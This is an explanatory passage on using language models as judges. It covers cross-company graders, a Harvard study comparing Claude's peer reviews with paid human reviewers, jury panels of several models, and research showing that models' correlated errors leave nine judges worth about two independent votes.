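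The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example saying only that the issue was complex and people disagree about it. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive or better supported.

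If Claude had been inflating its own grades, the gap should have been biggest on Claude's answers. But a grader can help its own model just as much by grading competitors strictly. In the first kind of case, most people would probably agree with Claude, since an answer that avoids the request isn't equal treatment. The second kind depends on how large a difference in persuasiveness the grader should tolerate. If Claude's own answers tend to be closely matched in depth, a grader that requires matching depth will favour Claude, even if it never recognises Claude's writing.

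Part of the gap may also arise because Anthropic couldn't set the same confidence threshold for both graders. The Claude grader's verdicts came from the probabilities it assigned to each possible grade, while GPT-5 reported only a grade. A second grader from another company is good for finding cases where the two disagree so that people can read them, but it doesn't show which grader is right.

### Claude against paid reviewers

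In October 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University used a judge from a rival company to test whether an AI could write better peer reviews of academic manuscripts than good human reviewers. Their paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134.

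These reviewers worked under better conditions than most. Experts in each field chose them, the service paid them well, and those who did good work were likely to get another paid assignment. They had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. In a follow-up survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the competing reviews in two ways. For the "matched" version, it had only the manuscript and the instructions that the human reviewers had received. For the "tuned" version, it had a prompt written for an AI reviewer and searched the web about 12 times per review.

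King and Worthington used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge because they didn't want a model grading work from its own family. For each paper, GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven topics applied, such as methods, framing and sources, so that a review wouldn't lose points for ignoring figures in a paper that had none. It then compared the two reviews overall and on each applicable topic, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was chosen both times.

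### The results, by judge

| Judge | Had the manuscript? | Preferred the AI review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 132 of 134 pairs |
| GPT-5.5, repeated as a check | Yes | At least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former journal editors | No | 26 of 30 judgements |

In the two remaining pairs of the first test, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict when the order changed. Counting each as a tie worth half a win gives the AI a win rate of 99.3%. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a figure label in the paper conflicts with this, appearing to show 134 wins out of 134, but the difference is too small to matter. On the separate topics, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, according to King and Worthington's summary of the results.

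GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews nearly 100% of the time, but that win rate doesn't measure how much better they were, because a small advantage in every pair would produce it as easily as a large one.

The study also checked reviewers' claims about the manuscripts. It used the matched version of the AI reviews for this check, so web searches can't explain the result.

| | Claims checked | Wrong | Error rate |
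|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviews | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% |
| Human reviews | 956 | 152 | 15.9% |

A claim counted as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Only 959 of the claims in the AI total were distinct. Most or all of the repeats probably come from the ten manuscripts with two human reviews, where the same AI review appears in two pairs.

This result depends least on anyone's taste. If a reviewer complains that a paper never reports its sample size, and the sample size is on page 4, the reviewer is wrong however well the complaint reads. But claims that the manuscript could neither support nor refute were included in the total without being counted as errors, so a reviewer who makes many of them gets a lower error rate. The rate also doesn't account for problems the reviewer missed or whether the correct claims were worth making.

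### What a rival's judge rules out

A judge's preference for an AI review over a human one has several possible sources:

preference = difference in quality + favour for its own model + favour for AI writing in general + order effects and random error

GPT-5.5 wrote none of the reviews, so the second term is zero or close to it. Running both orders removes most of the order effects. A general preference for AI writing remains, and a judge from Google or Meta might share it. The 2024 experiment with news summaries gives some reason to worry about this, since all three models showed their strongest self-preference when a person wrote the competing summary.

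A preference for AI writing largely cancels out when GPT-5.5 judges Claude's review against Gemini's, but it favors Claude when the other reviewer is a professor. A rival company's judge is therefore a better safeguard on a leaderboard of models than in a contest between models and people. The biologist Heng Li makes a similar objection to the Harvard study in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), citing earlier criticism that AIs think alike.

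King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and when the comparison included only reviews of similar length. That is fairly strong evidence that wording and length didn't decide the result, even though Tripathi and colleagues found that style alone can sway a judge.

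Rewriting a review doesn't change which problems it raises, though. Language models may share a preference for reviews of a certain kind, such as those that make a dozen specific, separate points. A human expert might use the same number of words to argue that the paper addresses the wrong question. If GPT-5.5 prefers the dozen points, it will choose the AI review whatever its style or length. Giving it the manuscript doesn't help either, because it will still have the same preference.

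Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other readers' finding that an LLM generated the seven topic categories and that nobody compared them with categories drawn up by people. This weakens the results for individual topics but matters less for the overall verdicts, which GPT-5.5 reached from the two reviews alone. Erz also says that the sample contained little qualitative research, where an argument about the whole paper may be worth more than a list of corrections.

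### How far thirty human judgements go

The three former editors are the study's main check against a preference that only language models share. Each judged ten randomly selected pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They chose the AI review 87% of the time. If the 30 judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%. If all three editors read the same ten pairs, their judgements could carry as little information as ten independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 56% to 97%, which is still above half. These editors preferred the AI reviews, so a preference peculiar to language models can't fully explain GPT-5.5's verdicts.

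The judgements can't show whether such a quirk added anything. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review about 12 percentage points more often than the editors did. Researchers use this difference to measure self-preference, so they would count it as a 12-point bias. But people also make random mistakes. On the assumptions used earlier for GDPval, one expert picks the better of two outputs about 82% of the time. If editors are equally reliable, and the AI review was better in every pair, they would choose it about 25 times out of 30. They chose it 26 times. The data therefore fit either an unbiased GPT-5.5 with fallible editors or perfect editors with a GPT-5.5 that leans towards AI writing.

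About 180 independent judgements would reduce the margin of error to 5 points, but they wouldn't fix the more basic problem that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts. Li argues that they therefore couldn't assess a review's scientific depth, and Erz reports doubts about whether they were experts in the papers' subjects. An editor in that position can see that a review is clear, specific and constructive, but would find it much harder to tell whether its main criticism is right or whether it missed a fatal flaw. Fluent writing would raise such an editor's opinion of a review for much the same reasons that it might raise GPT-5.5's rating.

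In the study, people judged the reviews without the manuscripts and a language model judged them with the manuscripts, but nobody who knew the manuscripts well compared the reviews. The people who wrote the manuscripts were the obvious candidates. They rated their human reviews highly, but nobody asked them to compare those reviews with Claude's.

Other studies that did ask authors have mixed results. Li's post cites Lemberger and colleagues (2026), who found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. It also cites Biswas and colleagues (2026), who surveyed authors after an AI system reviewed about 23,000 papers for the AAAI-26 conference. Those authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but said their main faults were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity. An editor who hasn't read the paper would struggle to notice the first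 two. Li admits that authors are biased too, since they may favour whichever review asks for less work.

The contest was also closer with expert readers in *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project in which scientists judged each criticism in AI and human reviews. GPT-5.2's reviews, each taken as a whole, matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. GPT-5.2 is older than Claude Opus 4.8, and it faced a harder comparison. If a paper has three human reviewers, an AI exactly as good as each of them would beat the best of the three only a quarter of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that AI reviews can compete with good human ones, but the rate is far below 132 wins in 134.

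King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI's review. Measuring this would avoid the question of taste better than adding another panel of judges, provided that experts in the field graded the revised papers without knowing which review had guided each revision. King and Worthington also disclosed that they created and run rapidPeer, although a finding that AI outperforms rapidPeer's paid reviewers hardly helps the service.

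## The 2024 proposal to replace one judge with a panel

A judge from a rival company isn't grading its own answers, but its other preferences still affect every verdict. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed pooling the verdicts of several judges instead. At the time, most evaluators who used an LLM judge relied on GPT-4 alone, which was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. Verga and colleagues argued that much grading doesn't need such a large model. Three small models from different companies would cost less, and because each would favour different answers, pooling their verdicts would cancel out some of their biases as well as their random mistakes.

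The team at Cohere used a panel of three models: the company's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results are now mainly of interest as a test of the idea.

### The panel against GPT-4

Five of the six datasets contained factual questions with a short reference answer. Each judge had to decide whether a chatbot's longer answer contained the reference answer, and the panel's decision was the majority vote. Cohere's annotators, who included copy editors, novelists and journalists, also made this decision for 3,133 answers. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa. GPT-4 did not judge the last two datasets, where the chatbots had to search several times to find an answer.

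| Dataset | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, single search | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | – | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | – | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |

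The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets that both judged. But GPT-4 was a surprisingly weak judge here, and every panel member also beat it on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge to decide whether an answer was true, when it only had to check whether two answers matched. A new prompt that told it not to overthink the task raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, so GPT-4 scored higher than the panel. If each uses the prompt that gives it the higher kappa, the panel still leads by 0.763 to 0.725, but the gap is only about a quarter of its original size.

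The sixth dataset was closer to expert comparison. The judges compared chatbots' answers to 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. Three judges often gave three different scores, so Verga and colleagues averaged them instead of taking a majority vote. They compared the resulting ranking of nine chatbots with that of Chatbot Arena's human voters. The panel's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.778, against 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4.

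Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the panel matched the voters on 32 pairs and GPT-4 on 30. GPT-4 mistakenly ranked another version of itself second instead of fourth. That fits the argument about self-preference, but a difference of two pairs is weak evidence that panels rank chatbots better.

Verga and colleagues also tested how evenly each judge scored the chatbots by measuring how much the error in its accuracy scores varied between chatbots. The standard deviation of this error was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge.

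The panel's three small models together cost $1.25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $4.25 per million of output. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, or seven to eight times as much.

### What averaging removes

A simple model shows why a panel can work and where it must fail. Yaniv (2012) describes a person's estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. If an LLM judge's score breaks down the same way, averaging the scores of k judges gives:

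panel's score = true quality + average of the k biases + average of the k random errors

Averaging the grades of k judges shrinks independent random error in proportion to 1/√k, just as averaging k gradings by one judge does, so the error with three judges is typically 58% as large as with one. But a panel also replaces one judge's bias with the average of several judges' biases, which is close to zero only if the judges are biased in different directions.

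When a judge compares two outputs, bias matters only when it favors one of them over the other. Suppose memo B is really 1 point better than memo A on a 10-point scale. The table shows how many points ahead each judge would put B, leaving out random error. A negative number means the judge prefers A.

| | Opposed biases: lean towards B | B's lead | Shared bias: lean towards B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
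| Judge 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Judge 2 | +1.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge 3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Panel average | −0.1 | +0.9 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

When the judges' biases are opposed, judge 1 alone would have chosen the wrong memo, but the panel's estimate is within 0.1 of the true lead. When the biases are shared, perhaps because A is padded and all three judges like length, the panel unanimously chooses the wrong memo. Unanimous agreement would probably make an evaluator more confident in the result.

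Adding judges can make a shared bias more harmful. Suppose B is the better output, but every judge leans 1.6 points towards A and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. One judge will wrongly choose A 73% of the time, a panel of three 85% of the time, and a panel of nine 96% of the time. A single judge's random errors sometimes favour B enough to produce the right answer, but a panel averages those errors out.

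Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn in *CARE* that averaging judges' scores can amplify mistakes when the judges all favour length or a certain style. Their method tries to separate quality from these other influences by analysing how the scores vary together, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. It normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the scores share. If all the judges reward length more than quality, the method could end up measuring length instead, unless the evaluator adds some human grades.

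Majority voting differs from averaging because it counts which memo each judge preferred but not by how much. If two judges put A ahead by 0.1 and the third puts B ahead by 3, A wins the vote but B wins on average. Voting therefore limits the influence of one extreme judge, but it lets two slightly biased judges outvote a good one.

### Self-preference in a panel

A mixed panel should reduce self-preference more than any other bias, since each judge favours a different model. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade their own and one another's answers to MT-Bench questions. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, a tie for first place. The other four judges all ranked Qwen last, and it also came last in the average of all five judges' scores.

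A panel need not require more gradings than a single judge, because the judges can take turns. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of allocating five gradings per question. When one randomly chosen judge did all the grading, its top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials. When the five judges took turns, the top model differed in 20% of trials. These figures measure agreement with the full panel rather than with people.

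Pooling judges' verdicts reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. On a panel with one judge from each family, an 8-point preference would still raise that family's average win rate by about 2 points. If all four families get a similar boost, comparisons among them stay roughly fair, but a model from a fifth company gets no boost. In the study, the choice of panel members changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family.

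Verga and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI each had both a judge on the panel and models in the ranking. For comparison, the test also included models from Mistral, which had no judge on the panel.

### Three-judge groups in 2026

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used their sentiment and toxicity ratings to test how much using three judges instead of one reduces bias. They combined their ten models with three prompts and four rating scales to create 120 judges, and each judge rated about 500 sentences for each quality. They converted every score to a scale from 1 to 7 and defined a judge's bias as its average score minus the average human score for the same sentences. They then compared the average absolute bias of single judges with that of groups of three.

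The best strategy combined three different models with different prompts and scales. It reduced the average bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. When the three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Adding a second judge brought the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little.

If judges' biases were scattered independently around zero, averaging three judges would reduce the typical bias by about 42%. The best strategy came close to that reduction, which suggests that its judges were biased in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that some models tended to rate too high and others too low on both tasks.

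One of the rating scales produced a shared bias instead. When judges rated toxicity from −3 to 3, their scores were on average 0.31 points too high. The average size of their biases, ignoring sign, was also 0.31, so almost all the judges must have scored too high, and averaging three different models on this scale would have removed almost none of the bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think that the judges interpreted 0 as "neutral". A judge that does this would give a harmless sentence a 0, the middle of the scale, which converts to 4 out of 7, whereas a human rater would give it a 1.

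The percentage reductions also make the practical gain look larger than it was. Single judges had an average bias of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so the best groups reduced it to about 0.04 and 0.10. A single judge's typical error on an individual sentence was much larger, at 0.37 and 0.61 points, and the group test did not measure whether combining judges reduced that error.

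The test compared models' ratings of single sentences with ratings by members of the public, so the study doesn't show how well a panel would choose between two legal memos. The study's definition of bias also includes general leniency or strictness, which cancels out even when a single judge compares two outputs. The test shows that different models can have opposing biases, but not whether they also have opposing preferences about length, formatting or argument.

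In harder grading tasks, grades from different companies' current models sometimes differ from human grades in the same direction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade seven sets of work, including learners' essays and chatbot replies, on ordered scales. On six of the seven, all three judges gave lower grades on average than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. Averaging the three judges' grades on those six sets would still have given a lower result than the human raters' average.

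### Better than which judge?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared their groups with the average single judge, and averaging can't make bias worse by that standard. Suppose a memo deserves a 6 and two judges give it a 5 and an 8. They are off by 1 and 2 points, or 1.5 on average, but their average score of 6.5 is off by only 0.5. If they give it a 7 and an 8, they are again off by 1.5 on average, and their average score of 7.5 is off by the same amount. Averaging two scores therefore does better than the average judge when the scores fall on opposite sides of the truth, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls bracketing, and otherwise does equally well. Since a positive result in the 2026 test was almost guaranteed, the informative part was the size of the improvement.

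In the 2024 data, the panel beat its average member on all five question sets, by 0.017 to 0.027, but its best member beat the panel on three of the five. The comparison with the best member matters more to evaluators who can choose their judge, because they have no reason to choose an average one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found that the best single judge could match or beat a panel.

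The difficulty is knowing in advance which judge is best. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, it was Haiku on three question sets and Command R on the other two. Averaging the kappas across all five sets shows what different choices would have achieved:

| Choice of judge | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Command R every time | 0.844 |
| Haiku every time | 0.853 |
| The panel every time | 0.861 |
| The best member for each set, chosen with hindsight | 0.862 |

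The panel did about as well as an evaluator who picked the right judge every time, and slightly better than one who always used Haiku. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and choosing the judge with hindsight favours the single judge, because a judge can score best partly by luck. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to choose the best judge on one set of human verdicts and test it against the panel on another.

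Newer judges also vary from task to task. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether it was complete. On one task in that study, a plain average of the judges scored 0.58, the best single judge scored 0.63, and an average weighted by regression scored 0.65. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, GLM-5.3 was the best judge of toxicity under four combinations of prompt and scale but ninth of ten under two others.

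In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) analysed the same choice mathematically for human judges. They concluded that a weighted average of judgements is almost always better than trying to pick the best judge, unless one can identify that judge with certainty. They also found that the most useful judge to add is the one who differs most from the rest, even if another candidate is more skilled. For an LLM panel, this would favour a weaker model with unusual errors over a stronger one that resembles the current members.

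However, a weak judge can make a panel worse. GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.509 under the prompt written for GPT-4 helped push the panel below Haiku, which reached 0.757 alone. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that with standard pooling, a single corrupted judge can in theory bias the result without limit. A 7-point scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If two judges correctly give an answer a 1 and a broken one gives it a 7, the average is 3, while the median is still 1.

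## Nine judges, about two votes: errors that models share

Combining judges can't remove a mistake that they all make. Several research groups have measured how often language models go wrong on the same items, and found that it happens often enough to cancel most of the benefit of adding judges.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter picks the right one with the same probability p, and the voters are independent. If p is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below 50%, each extra voter makes the group worse. For three voters:

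P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Judges who are each right 68% of the time would be right 76% of the time as a panel of three and 87% as a panel of nine.

Independent judges will still agree often, because they are all trying to find the same answer. Independence means that, for a given right answer, knowing that one judge made a mistake doesn't change the probability that the next judge will make one too. Suppose that 20 memo pairs out of 100 contain a trap like the placeholder fuel price in the freight task. Each judge has a 30% chance of choosing correctly on those pairs and a 75% chance on the other 80. One judge will be right on 66% of all pairs, three on 72% and nine on 78%. A panel of thousands would be right on 80%, because it would get almost every ordinary pair right and almost every trap wrong.

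Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" among human voters. Under more defensible assumptions, they prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Even that may be too optimistic, because under some later theorems the best group can be small, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

### Nine models from seven families

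In May 2026, Kohli measured how far a panel of nine LLM judges falls short of independence. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The judges did a task called natural language inference. A judge might read "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is performing for a crowd", then say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use this format. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

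Kohli then recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. The average correlation, φ, is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. On MNLI it was 0.391. Two judges who are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 19%.

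The effective number of votes comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where interviewing two neighbours tells a pollster less than interviewing two strangers. If each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With independent judges, φ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's:

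n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and for three, this gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68

Going from three judges to nine triples the cost and adds about half an independent vote. Five judges are worth 1.95 votes, and at this correlation, adding more judges can never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. An evaluator who treats nine verdicts on a memo as independent will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

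Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently. The table compares this prediction with the real panel's accuracy. The last column gives results from a later test on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
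| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The prediction for MNLI is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for two answers, mainly because MNLI has three labels. The wrong votes can split between the two incorrect labels, so the right label can win with fewer than five votes.

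Some items are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even when judges have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed, and simulating the votes separately at each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels. But these levels measure difficulty for people, so an item that is easy for people but misleading for language models counts as easy. The errors it causes then look like a failure of independence, and a panel of language models can't correct them.

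### Where the errors coincide

All nine judges, which are models from seven companies, were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Kohli calculates that this would happen on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. In about half of the 51 cases, the judges shared a bias toward contradiction. They mostly labeled the item a contradiction when people did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

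In 22 of the 51 cases, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label that counted as correct, so the models may have picked a reasonable alternative. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than was hoped in the 2024 proposal for panels. The errors of two models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth. A mixed panel can still reduce self-preference, but it doesn't make the judges'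 other errors independent.

Changing the prompt didn't help either. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' output left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the panel to 1.94 votes and lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%, perhaps because the models reasoned their way to the same wrong answers.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items. That estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from the pool of 100, so it doesn't describe a real group of ten people, who might share habits.

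### Unanimous verdicts and the best judge

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Judges with the same accuracy whose errors were independent would almost never be unanimously wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented. But if an evaluator accepted every unanimous verdict, about one in eleven of them would be wrong.

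On MNLI, the panel beat its average member, which was right on 67.5% of items, but beat its best member by only two items in 1,000. It lost to its best member on the other three datasets, by 6.5 points on SNLI. Finding the best judge still requires correct labels, but the result shows that a majority vote can override a better judge's correct answer when several weaker judges make the same mistake.

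Removing a judge often made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges raised it by less. Llama 4 Scout contributed most to the effective number of votes, although it was slightly less accurate than average.

### Thirty-two judges, counted three ways

Kohli's judges were already behind the newest models in May 2026. In September, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from ten companies. On 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes by Kish's formula, slightly less than Kohli's nine judges were. The MNLI result implies an average error correlation of about 0.49, up from 0.39 in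 Kohli's panel. Newer models may make more similar mistakes, but the increase could also come from the choice of models, since as many as five were from one company.

Li and colleagues argue that a panel's effective size depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose 60% of people choose label A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. If the evaluator only counts right and wrong answers, B and C are the same mistake, and a panel that votes unanimously for A is perfect. But an evaluator may want to measure how opinion divides, as when GDPval reports how often professionals would prefer a model's work. The unanimous panel would then be badly wrong, because it would show no support for B or C.

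To measure this, Li and colleagues compare the panel's split with the human split and add up the squared differences. The unanimous panel's error is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.26

A randomly chosen person's vote would have an expected error of 0.54 on the same item, and the average of m people's votes would have an error of 0.54/m. The panel is therefore about as accurate as the average vote of two people (0.54/0.26), even if it contains 32 judges.

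Li and colleagues also count how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, whether or not those departures cancel out. On this measure, a panel is worth as many people as it would take to produce the same variety. The three measures give quite different sizes for the same 32 judges:

| What the size measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
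| Closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of departures from the human split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The last row is the most favorable but the least useful to someone who needs accurate results, because it doesn't account for how large the judges' errors are or whether they push the average in the same direction. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge panel in which variety rises by 14% while the error in the panel's split rises by 25%.

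Averaging 32 independent judges would leave about 3% of the variation in their errors, but in the real panel 34% to 44% remained. A constant lean towards one label accounted for only 11% of the panel's error in matching the human split on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on AlphaNLI. The rest varied from item to item. This makes shared errors harder to fix than a simple bias such as leniency, because subtracting a fixed amount from every verdict would leave most of the error.

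The pattern also held outside language inference. A different panel of 32 judges was tested on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. Measured by right-or-wrong errors, the panel was equivalent to 1.68 independent votes. Measured by closeness to the human split, it was equivalent to about 1.5 people.

### Replacing strong judges with different ones

Li and colleagues then asked whether a better choice of judges would help. They tested every possible panel of five or seven judges from each pool of 32, more than three million panels per dataset, and compared them with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. On all four datasets and at both sizes, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate judges.

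Such a panel could be found without searching through millions, by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing at most two of them. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and variety by 25% to 56%. Searching only for accuracy raised it by 0.7 to 2.7 points. In the search for variety, the judges removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. The strong judges were redundant because they made the same mistakes, so a weaker judge with different mistakes added more. Davis-Stober and colleagues had reached the same conclusion mathematically for human judges.

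These gains are probably overstated. Li and colleagues chose the panels and measured their accuracy on the same items, so some panels won partly by luck. A gain of 0.1 points is a single item in 1,000. The search also needs correct labels, so someone who has only the judges' votes can't run it.

### Asking the same model again

Some evaluators build a panel by running one model several times. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang tested this on the 419 pairs in LLMBar. One verdict from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. The majority of five got about eight more pairs right than the single verdict, a difference that could easily be chance.

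This judge was worse than a coin flip, so Condorcet's theorem predicts that accuracy would fall to about 43% with five independent votes. The error correlations better explain why the panel's accuracy hardly changed. On this benchmark, they were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, so five verdicts counted as less than 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models, they were 0.66 to 0.71, so five verdicts counted as about 1.3.

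Yang, Hou and Yang also tested whether the correlation could predict the accuracy of these panels. When they assumed independence, their predictions had a typical error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise judgements. Accounting for the correlation reduced those errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. So an evaluator who knows one judge's accuracy and how often its repeated verdicts go wrong together can estimate the benefit of more repeats before running them. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

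### Using the pattern of votes

A majority vote ignores which judges agreed. If two judges nearly always vote together, their agreement is weak evidence, and a method that knows this can give it less weight. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom's direction depends partly on the others. Here each judge's vote depends on the true label and on the other judges' votes:

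P(votes | true label) ∝ exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k)

Here v_j is 1 if judge j votes for label 1 and 0 otherwise. h_j describes judge j's own tendency to vote for label 1, and W_jk describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote for it together. The second sum covers every pair of judges. In the most general version, both h and W can depend on the true label.

The paper gives an example with three judges and two equally common labels. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, and judge 2 usually disagrees with them.

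| | Votes for label 1 when the truth is 0 | Votes for label 1 when the truth is 1 | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 2.8% | 38.3% | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 98.0% | 25.5% | 1 |

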